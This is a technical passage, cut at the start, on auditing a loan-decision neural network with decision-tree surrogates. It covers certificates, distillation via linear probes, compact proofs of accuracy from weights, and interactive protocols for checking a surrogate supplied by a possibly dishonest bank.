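| Low debt | – | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
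| Low debt, home | – | – | 0.050 | 0 |

The path tests debt, home and guarantor, and these three features determine the decision. For an applicant with high debt, debt alone determines it, so an auditor who ran the check after every step could stop after the first.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced certificates to machine learning in 2018 under the name *anchors*. Their greedy method adds the feature that most increases the share of applications with the same decision. After "low debt", neither "home" nor "no guarantor" increases that share by itself, so the method may add all 97 irrelevant features before either of them. Choosing features by noise sensitivity avoids this problem because noise sensitivity drops when either feature becomes known.

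For a random application, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns an ε-error certificate whose size is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average size of the network's smallest error-free certificates. The number of queries is polynomial in these quantities and n. Finding the smallest certificate for a particular application, even approximately, is much harder. The algorithm avoids that difficulty because it may fail on some applications and its size bound depends on an average over all of them.

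Estimating the scores to within η takes on the order of n/η² runs of the network per question. For 100 features and η = 0.01, that is about a million runs per question, or 20 million for a path of 20 questions. Building the whole tree would take about a trillion runs.

The bound on certificate size is far too loose to help in practice. If all constants are set to 1, error-free certificates average two features, and ε and δ are both 0.1, the proof allows paths of more than 10^58 questions. The auditor has to rely on step 5, which checks each certificate separately.

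The proof also limits which networks the method can help with. It uses a theorem by Clifford Smyth, which implies that if most inputs have short error-free certificates, some fairly shallow tree approximates the network on uniform inputs. The method therefore helps when a tree of moderate depth has too many leaves to read. It cannot shorten explanations of parity, because every certificate with less than 50% error must include all the features.

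Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Query Complexity of Certification* that finding an error-free certificate of size k takes at least about 2^k queries in general. For monotone networks, the algorithm that Gupta and Manoj (2022) give in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* uses only on the order of k·log n queries, if every input has a certificate of size k.

### What single explanations leave out

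An auditor who can follow any path can still learn some things about the whole tree. She can measure its fidelity by computing its answers on a random sample, which provides guarantee (a). She can also compute the first three levels, but reading only those leaves her with a depth-3 tree again, with whatever fidelity that depth allows. To find out whether the tree uses postcode, she has to sample paths. If postcode appears on none of 300 random paths, she can state with 95% confidence that it appears on fewer than 1% of paths. Bressan and colleagues point out that a global explanation built from certificates would have to combine the certificates of every possible input.

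Certificates that do not come from a single tree reveal even less. Under the majority rule with 99 features, an approved applicant has at least 50 features in her favor. Any 12 of these form a certificate with about 10% error, so there are at least 121 billion such certificates. A lender who chose which certificate to show could always leave out postcode and still give a valid explanation every time.

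The uniform distribution causes a further problem, which Blanc, Lange and Tan call the main limitation of their work. The network with ten warning flags refuses 99.95% of coin-flip applications, so the empty set is a valid certificate for any refused applicant, with error below 0.1%. The explanation for the refusal would be that almost everyone is refused, even though the network approves most real applicants.

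Explanations are even weaker evidence when the lender supplies them and the auditor cannot query the network. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. To check an explanation, she needs other cases that it covers. The paper proves that the number of cases she needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of inputs that any explanation covers. On uniform inputs, a certificate with 20 features covers about one application in a million, so even a large file would probably contain no second example. An auditor who can query the network can generate such examples herself, as in step 5. *XAudit* (2022) finds that explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs, but the reduction varies greatly with the type of explanation and the class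 of model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data.

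## Using the network's internal structure

An auditor who has the network's parameters can record both its decision on any application and its *activations*, the numbers that individual neurons output. If the network has in effect learned a small tree, it may compute the tree's intermediate steps. The auditor could then look for those steps in the activations instead of searching through every possible tree.

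### PAC-distillation

*Distillation* means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines the task by analogy with PAC learning. The definition uses a source class F, such as a set of neural networks, and a target class G, such as the trees of depth d with s leaves. The algorithm receives a network f from F, including its weights, and random inputs from a distribution D. For every f in F and every D, it must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model g in G with error at most ε, or at most opt + ε in the agnostic version. The algorithm can use f to label the inputs, so distillation is never harder than learning.

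Whether using the network's internal structure makes the problem easier depends on the class F. The lower bounds on DT-Construction apply when F contains every circuit that some small tree matches on D. Boix-Adserà does not expect arbitrary networks to distill into something simple, so he limits F to networks whose activations have a particular structure.

### The linear representation hypothesis

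Write φ(x) for the list of all activations on input x. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these activations, w·φ(x), fitted to reproduce some property of the input. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, linear probes can read meaningful properties from trained networks. Boix-Adserà makes this precise for a given set of functions and a number τ. Every function g in the set must have a list of weights w with

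w·φ(x) = g(x) for every input x, and ‖w‖ ≤ τ,

where ‖w‖, the *norm*, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

For a decision tree, the set contains one function per node, which is the AND of the answers that lead to it. The loan tree has 11 nodes, including its leaves. The AND for the question about time in the job is "missed a payment and does not have high debt", which is 1 for applicants who reach that question and 0 for everyone else.

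A probe applied only to the inputs cannot compute an AND. If a weighted sum of two features is 0 whenever at most one of them is 1, it is also 0 when both are. But a neuron that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the AND exactly, so a probe that includes this neuron needs only a weight of 1 on it. If the network scaled the neuron's output down by a factor of 100, the weight would have to be 100. The limit τ therefore excludes properties that are present only as very faint signals.

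### Building a tree from probes

The algorithm finds the readable ANDs, then assembles them into a tree:

1. Start with the empty AND, which is 1 for every application.
2. Fit a linear probe to each AND on the current list, using uniformly random inputs. Discard the AND if no probe with norm at most τ comes close to it.
3. Extend each remaining AND by one more condition in every possible way, and return to step 2 until the ANDs have d conditions.
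4. For each AND found, use examples from D to estimate the share of applications that satisfy it and are approved, minus the share that satisfy it and are refused.
5. Find the best tree with s leaves whose nodes all come from the list, by dynamic programming.

The sum of the step 4 numbers for the leaves marked "approve", minus the sum for the leaves marked "refuse", equals 2 × fidelity − 1, where fidelity is that of the tree. Step 5 therefore maximizes fidelity.

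Step 2 makes the algorithm fast. On uniform inputs, ANDs of different features are very different functions, so only a limited number of them can be written as weighted sums of the same neurons with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4)·τ²·A ANDs with k conditions can pass, where A is the average of ‖φ(x)‖². This bound does not depend on n, and each AND that passes has at most 2n extensions.

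The total running time is polynomial in n, s, 2^d, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ, the number of neurons and the largest norm of φ(x), so depth no longer appears in the exponent of n. For uniform inputs, the factor 2^d also disappears, whereas the fastest known method that uses only queries takes slightly more than polynomial time.

If FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can find nearly perfect trees of depth d this quickly for every network and distribution. This is consistent with the faster result because the networks in the lower bounds need not compute the tree's steps. In the translator example, the network approves if any feature is 1, which it can compute with a single neuron that is active only when all four features are 0. The three-leaf tree needs the AND "Ana's feature is 0 and Ben's is 0", and no weighted sum of that neuron and the four inputs equals this AND on every input.

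Boix-Adserà states the theorem for networks that compute a small tree exactly, but steps 4 and 5 do not need that assumption. The proof also shows that the returned tree is nearly as faithful as any tree of the same size whose ANDs all pass the probes. This is weaker than guarantee (b), because step 2 discards ANDs that the network does not represent, and a better tree might use one of them.

### Experiments on synthetic trees

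Boix-Adserà generated five random trees of each depth from 2 to 5 on 100 features and trained a five-layer network on each. The implementation kept a fixed number of ANDs per level, those with the smallest probe errors, instead of applying the threshold τ. The last column shows how often the recovered trees agreed with the originals:

| Depth | ANDs kept per level | Probes | Share of all possible ANDs | Agreement |
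|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4,090 | 0.3% | 100% for four trees, 87% for one |
| 4 | 10 | 6,023 | 0.009% | 74% to 88% |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% for all five |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69% to 81% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 100% for four trees, 97% for one |

The method tests only a small share of the ANDs, but it is not necessarily faster than exhaustive search at this size, because each probe is a small training run of 100 iterations on 1,000 examples. With 5,000 neurons, and if every iteration uses all the examples, one probe takes about 500 million steps. At a billion steps a second, the 539,362 probes take about three days. In the realizable case, exhaustive search at depth 5 needs only about 16,800 examples and takes just under two days.

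The advantage appears with more features. With 1,000 features and the same number of ANDs kept, there would be at most 8 million probes, which would take about 46 days, while the exhaustive search would take more than 700 years.

Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, had less success with a harder task. Their networks learned algorithms on six-point graphs, in which each point repeatedly updates one bit by applying a small decision tree to the other points' bits. At depth 2, the network was always right, but the distilled model was right only about 75% of the time. Probing every possible AND did not improve the depth 2 result, so discarding the wrong ANDs cannot be the whole explanation. The program also used shortcuts when assembling the trees, because the full calculation was too large even for six points. At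 depth 3, the distilled models were right about 90% of the time.

Le and Weber also tested the hypothesis directly by probing for the steps of the true algorithm. Their probes had nonzero errors, and a strict limit on the norm increased those errors by a factor of about four to nine.

### How far the hypothesis holds in real models

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that networks represent all features linearly, and a weak version, that they represent some features linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models, although linear probes approximate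 some features well.

The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis separately for each model, layer, feature and dataset. They list Boix-Adserà's theorem among the results that do not apply where the hypothesis fails.

The choice of features can determine what an auditor finds. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99% of the time. An auditor whose features for describing applicants differ from the network's might likewise miss a tree that is there. How often a relation appears in the training data may also matter. In two language models, the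 relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the rarer relation between a company and its chief executive was not.

The definition also requires the same weights to work for every input. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that separated true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*). During a conversation in which the model appeared to claim consciousness, the probes' classifications reversed for questions on that topic but stayed about the same for general science questions.

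Most of this evidence concerns single concepts, but distillation requires ANDs of several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which one layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable, as long as few features are active at once. Probes on such inputs would not help the auditor at depth 2, because every pair would pass. Hänni and colleagues also found two features that are each weakly readable, but no single layer of the usual kind can make their AND linearly separable.

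More flexible probes would not solve the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. Such probes could therefore fit almost any AND, whether or not training had put it in the network.

Lee and colleagues stress that a successful linear probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. This does not affect the surrogate's fidelity, which depends only on the network's decisions, but an auditor should not assume that the network reaches those decisions by following the tree.

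### Proving accuracy from the weights

After distillation, the auditor still has to run the network on a sample to certify the tree's fidelity. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead derive a certificate from the weights. They use mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement, to write short proofs that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs.

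Each proof has two parts. A program computes a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that for any weights this number is at most the network's accuracy. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, the program returns a lower number, but the guarantee still holds.

They tested this on small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Each had one layer and one *attention head*, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets. They trained 151 models from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. In an audit, "output the largest number" is the surrogate, so a proof of accuracy provides guarantee (a) without any risk of an unlucky sample.

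In each model, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to into the output. The last number in the sequence also has a small direct effect on the output.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this understanding to different degrees. The simplest runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The "cubic" proof, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position, checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Instead of 5, 20, 50, 30, for example, it checks sequences such as 5, 5, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. If the model is right on all of these, it is also right on the original because of how attention averages its inputs. The "sub-cubic" proofs are faster still because they group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst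 case among them.

| Proof | Operations | Time at a billion a second | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2^47 | 39 hours | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.03 seconds | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.002 seconds | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | 2^21 | 0.002 seconds | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, crude bound on the last number's direct effect | 2^21 | 0.002 seconds | 0.0003% |

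The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Measuring the accuracy to within one percentage point on 18,400 random sequences would take about 2^37 operations, at the same number of operations per sequence, so the cubic proof also takes much less computation than sampling.

The fourth row shows the effect of a single refinement. When two parts of the calculation depend on the same number, a crude proof uses the worst case for each part, even if they occur at different values of that number. Moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases doubled the proven accuracy. Bounds were also tighter for models that followed the simple mechanism more closely.

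### Errors that add up

The shortest proofs give weak bounds because the researchers' description of the network is not exact. It leaves out small terms in the weights that have no known pattern. The errors from these terms mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all have the same sign. If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 100 in magnitude, but in the worst case it is 10,000.

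The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of it. The program could save time by simplifying each matrix before multiplying, but it would then have to assume that the errors from the dropped parts combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors do not build up.

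Gross was more optimistic in an interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). He said he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, though one might have to rearrange networks so that what works on average works systematically.

### Larger networks

Later proofs cover new kinds of network, but not much larger ones. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no *MLP layers*, the layers of ordinary neurons that make up much of a language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an MLP layer with 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Each neuron works like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, so the standard error formula for such approximations gives a useful bound for the layer. Computing this bound takes time proportional to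 the number of weights in the layer.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof of accuracy ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

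In all these cases, researchers had to work out the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this step with a *crosscoder*, which represents the activations in many layers as combinations of a few shared features. On TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous, again because the error terms were too large. Proofs that give meaningful bounds for a complete model have therefore not gone beyond one-layer networks trained on a toy task.

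Papers on larger transformers make weaker claims. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies parts of TinyLlama, a small general-purpose language model. It assumes a limit on how much each part can amplify errors and measures the errors on sample prompts, so its results are not guaranteed to hold for all inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a transformer's attention, but only for small changes to one input.

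Another approach, suggested by Gross and colleagues, replaces worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any input. They track the activations' averages and correlations from layer to layer, so that errors can cancel as they do in practice. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and it did especially well on rare events, which a random sample can easily miss. But these networks had random, untrained weights, and the theoretical guarantee covers the average error over such networks, so an auditor could not yet use the method to certify a particular trained network.

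## Checking a surrogate supplied by the network's owner

An auditor who lacks the computing power for a search at depth 5 or 6 could ask the bank to do it, since the bank has the network and probably far more computing power. But an owner with an interest in the outcome can supply a surrogate that makes the network look better than it is. The auditor therefore needs to be able to check the tree with much less computation than finding it would take.

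The auditor can check guarantee (a) by sampling, no matter who made the tree. Guarantee (b) is harder to check, because the tree's own error does not show whether a better tree of the same depth exists.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced *PAC verification* for this situation. A *prover*, here the bank, exchanges messages with a *verifier*, here the auditor, who finally either outputs a hypothesis or rejects. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

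- *Completeness*: if the prover follows the protocol, the verifier outputs a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε.
- *Soundness*: whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier does not output a hypothesis with a larger error.

In the realizable case opt is zero, so measuring the tree's error is enough. In the agnostic case, the auditor also needs evidence that opt is not much smaller than the error she measured. Proof that the bank ran a particular training program correctly would not provide that evidence, because the program may have used skewed data or gotten stuck at a poor solution.

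For very simple rules, the bank can supply the evidence directly. For example, if every rule in the class has the form "approve if income is at least t", the bank can show that 8% of all applicants earn under 30,000 and were approved, while another 8% earn over 40,000 and were refused. A rule with t below 30,000 gets the whole second group wrong, and any other rule gets the whole first group wrong. Every rule therefore has an error of at least 8%, and the auditor can confirm both figures by sampling. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a *certificate of loss*. The best certificate may show only half of the true opt, so it supports the weaker guarantee 2·opt + ε. For rules that join d such thresholds side by side, checking takes about √d examples, while learning takes about d.

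### The protocol for large Fourier coefficients

For richer classes, including decision trees, the auditor does part of the learning herself and uses the bank only to answer queries. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes uniformly random inputs, labeled by a fixed function. The auditor has random examples, and the bank can run the network on any input. She wants to find every exclusive-or of features whose Fourier coefficient is at least τ in absolute value.

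She can estimate any single coefficient from her examples, but 100 features have 2^100 of them. If the bank sent her a list, her estimates would expose any wrong entries, but she could not detect omissions. She therefore computes the list herself, in rounds:

1. She takes m fresh examples, secretly picks one feature, and flips it in all of them.
2. She forms the set H of all exclusive-ors of the flipped examples. It has up to 2^m members. She sends the bank a randomly chosen set of inputs that generates H, which hides the ones she started from.
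3. For every member of H and every feature, the bank flips that feature and reports the network's decision on the result.
4. When the bank flips the secret feature in one of her flipped examples, it recreates the original example. She already knows that decision, and she rejects if the bank's answer differs.
5. She computes a list of exclusive-ors from the answers.

For instance, she may know that the network refused the application 1011. She secretly picks the third feature, flips it and sends 1001. The bank has to report the decisions on 0001, 1101, 1011 and 1000, and it cannot tell that she already knows the decision on 1011.

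Suppose an exclusive-or ℓ matches the network on noticeably more than half of all inputs. In step 5, the auditor guesses the values of ℓ on the inputs that generate H. A correct guess gives her ℓ on all of H, because the value of ℓ on a combination of inputs is the exclusive-or of its values on each. She then compares ℓ(x) with the network's decision on x with feature i flipped. The two differ for most x in H if feature i belongs to ℓ and agree for most x otherwise, so a majority vote for each feature reveals ℓ. She repeats the calculation for every possible guess.

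If the bank falsifies more than a share τ/4 of the answers for some feature, each round exposes the bank with probability at least τ/(4n). If it falsifies fewer, each round still finds all the large coefficients with probability at least one half. About (4n/τ)·log(1/δ) rounds are therefore enough to either expose the bank or find these coefficients. The auditor then estimates the listed coefficients from random examples and outputs a weighted sum of exclusive-ors rather than a tree.

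The list lets the auditor bound how well any tree can do on uniform inputs. The coefficients of a tree with s leaves have a total weight of at most s, so the coefficients missing from the list can change its error by at most τs/2. To know the error of every eight-leaf tree to within 0.02, the auditor needs τ = 0.005. With 100 features and 95% confidence, the protocol then needs about 350,000 rounds, 15 million examples and up to 880 trillion answers per round, according to the formulas. An exhaustive depth-3 search needs 207,000 examples and a little over three minutes. The protocol's value is theoretical. With an untrusted helper, an auditor who has only random examples can solve a problem in polynomial time that researchers believe she could not solve in polynomial time alone.

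### Verifying juntas

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara et al., 2024) reduced the number of examples the verifier needs. Its verifier for k-juntas uses 2^k·poly(k/ε) random examples regardless of the number of features, n, while the bank's own learner needs a number that grows with log n. This protocol also assumes uniform inputs.

The bank sends a junta, and the auditor measures its error. She separately estimates the error of the best k-junta, using an existing test that does not have to find that junta. She accepts if the two errors differ by at most 2ε/3. The test needs queries, which she again delegates to the bank after hiding a known example among them. A test might, for instance, need the decisions on two random applications and on their exclusive-or. Each of the three is uniformly random by itself, so she can put a known example in any of the three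 places and choose the other two to preserve the exclusive-or relation.

If the test makes q queries, a single false answer has a 1/q chance of falling on the known example. The auditor therefore repeats the test about 200·q·ln(1/δ) times. With q = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs about 600,000 known examples and 600 million answers from the bank.

A depth-3 tree uses at most seven features, so it is a 7-junta. If the best 7-junta has an error of 10%, every depth-3 tree has an error of at least 10%. The best depth-3 tree can do much worse than the best 7-junta, because a 7-junta can be an exclusive-or of seven features, which no depth-3 tree predicts better than chance.

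### Delegating the exhaustive search

Gur and colleagues also give a protocol that works for every distribution and returns a member of the class, so it can provide guarantee (b) for a tree on real applicants:

1. The auditor draws a sample large enough to measure every tree in the class, and sends it to the bank with the network's decisions.
2. The bank returns a tree that it says is nearly the best on this sample.
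3. The bank proves that no other tree in the class does noticeably better on the sample.

Step 3 uses an interactive proof system by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which lets a verifier check a long but highly parallel computation in little more time than it takes to read the input. A proof that the computation was done correctly is enough here because the auditor chose the data.

The computation in the paper runs every tree on every example, which is infeasible for the 4.3 × 10^71 trees of depth 5. But the recursion for exhaustive search is also highly parallel, so the same proof system should work for it. At depth 5, with 100 features and 843,000 examples, that search takes 98 days on one processor. A bank with 1,000 processors could finish it in under three hours. Producing the proof could add considerable time, since Goldwasser and colleagues warn that general-purpose proof systems are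 often impractical.

The auditor can have the bank label most of the sample and check only a few labels herself, as the verifier does with the prover's labels in the protocol of Gur and colleagues. If the bank mislabels more than 1% of the applications, 300 random checks will find a wrong label with 95% probability. If it mislabels fewer, the measured error of each tree changes by at most one percentage point.

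The auditor still needs the applications, and other results limit how few she can use. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the number of examples a verifier needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the VC dimension. Gur and colleagues point out that their protocol can use fewer labeled examples because a fixed function determines the labels, as a network does in an audit. But Goldwasser and colleagues constructed classes for which verification takes nearly as many random examples as learning, even when every label is the same, because the verifier has to learn about the distribution of inputs.

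In 2026, Bun and colleagues extended verification under arbitrary distributions to unions of k disjoint boxes, such as the approving leaves of a tree with numeric features. The bank sends its best hypothesis and a full description of the applicant distribution, and the auditor tests whether that description differs from her sample in any way that matters for the class. For a fixed number of features n, she needs about k^(6/7)·(log k)^n examples, times a large power of 1/ε. This number eventually grows more slowly than k, but with two features and all constants set to 1, it is smaller than k only when k exceeds 10^24.

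The check could be easier if a ​rival also submitted a surrogate to the auditor. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a verifier who hears from two competing provers, one of them honest. Suppose the bank and a consumer group each submit a tree and claim that it matches the network exactly. The auditor can refute at least one claim by running the network on a single application where the trees differ. If she has only random examples and the trees differ on a share η of applicants, she needs on the order of 1/η examples to be likely to get one where they differ.

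### Explanations for one decision at a time

A lender may supply a separate explanation with each decision instead of a tree. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg model an explanation for applicant x as a region R that contains x, together with a simple rule g that should match the network inside R. The explanation's *local loss* is the share of applicants in R for whom g and the network give different decisions. The auditor sets a limit γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. She sees n random applicants with their decisions and explanations, and cannot run the network on anyone else.

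The difficulty depends on the *locality* λ, the smallest probability of any region. Let η be the larger of her two error tolerances, one for γ and one for the estimated share. For almost any distribution with a continuous feature, and any method she might use, there are a network and a set of explanations for which her estimate is wrong with probability at least one third if

n ≤ c₀ / (η·λ^(1 − c₁η)),

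where c₀ and c₁ are constants. This holds for small η even if every region is a box and every rule gives a constant answer.

The proof divides the inputs into boxes. The explanation in every box is "approve", but the network rejects a random part of each box. The proof constructs two kinds of network that differ in their share of bad explanations. An auditor who sees fewer than about 1/η applicants from the same box learns nothing about which kind of network she is auditing.

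Suppose each explanation sets conditions on 50 independent numeric features, and each condition, such as "income above the median", holds for half of the applicants. Each region then covers one applicant in 2^50. With η = 0.01, the constants in the proof imply that even 27 billion applicants are not enough. For 20 features, the same constants rule out only samples of up to about 130, so a direct calculation is more informative. To measure one explanation's local loss to within ten percentage points, the auditor needs 184 applicants from its region. The region covers about one applicant in a million, so she would need a file of 193 million applicants.

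Larger regions make the audit feasible. If the auditor uses half of the sample to check the explanations in the other half, a sample of order 1/η² + 1/(λγ²η²) is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. But accurate explanations may not be possible over large regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a simple network on D numeric features for which a linear explanation at certain points either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−D) of inputs. For 100 features, that fraction is less than one input in 10^47.

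A single global tree avoids this problem because it predicts the decision for every applicant, so the auditor can use the whole sample to estimate its fidelity. A sample of 18,400 applicants is enough to measure fidelity to within one percentage point, however small the tree's leaves are.

### What the auditor must control

The auditor has to choose the inputs herself. If the bank left the self-employed out of the file, the loan tree that is wrong about all of them would appear to have a fidelity of 0.99 instead of 0.94. She should draw the sample from a complete register of applications, and only after the bank has committed to a tree.

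She also needs to be sure that the answers to her queries come from the network. If the bank runs the network for her, it could return the tree's answers instead, and she would measure perfect fidelity. Hiding examples with known decisions among her queries protects her only if she obtained those decisions independently and the bank cannot tell these examples from her other queries. Both query protocols meet the second condition by making each query uniformly random. If her known examples are real applicants, a query with randomly filled features would stand out.

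Finally, she needs evidence that the network she audits is the one that decides real cases. The bank can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would reveal any later change to them but not whether the lending system uses them. To check that, the auditor can collect decisions that applicants received and run the audited network on their applications, exactly as the lending system received them. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, she can state with 95% confidence that the two systems differ on fewer than 1% of applicants. She has to repeat the comparison whenever the bank updates its model.
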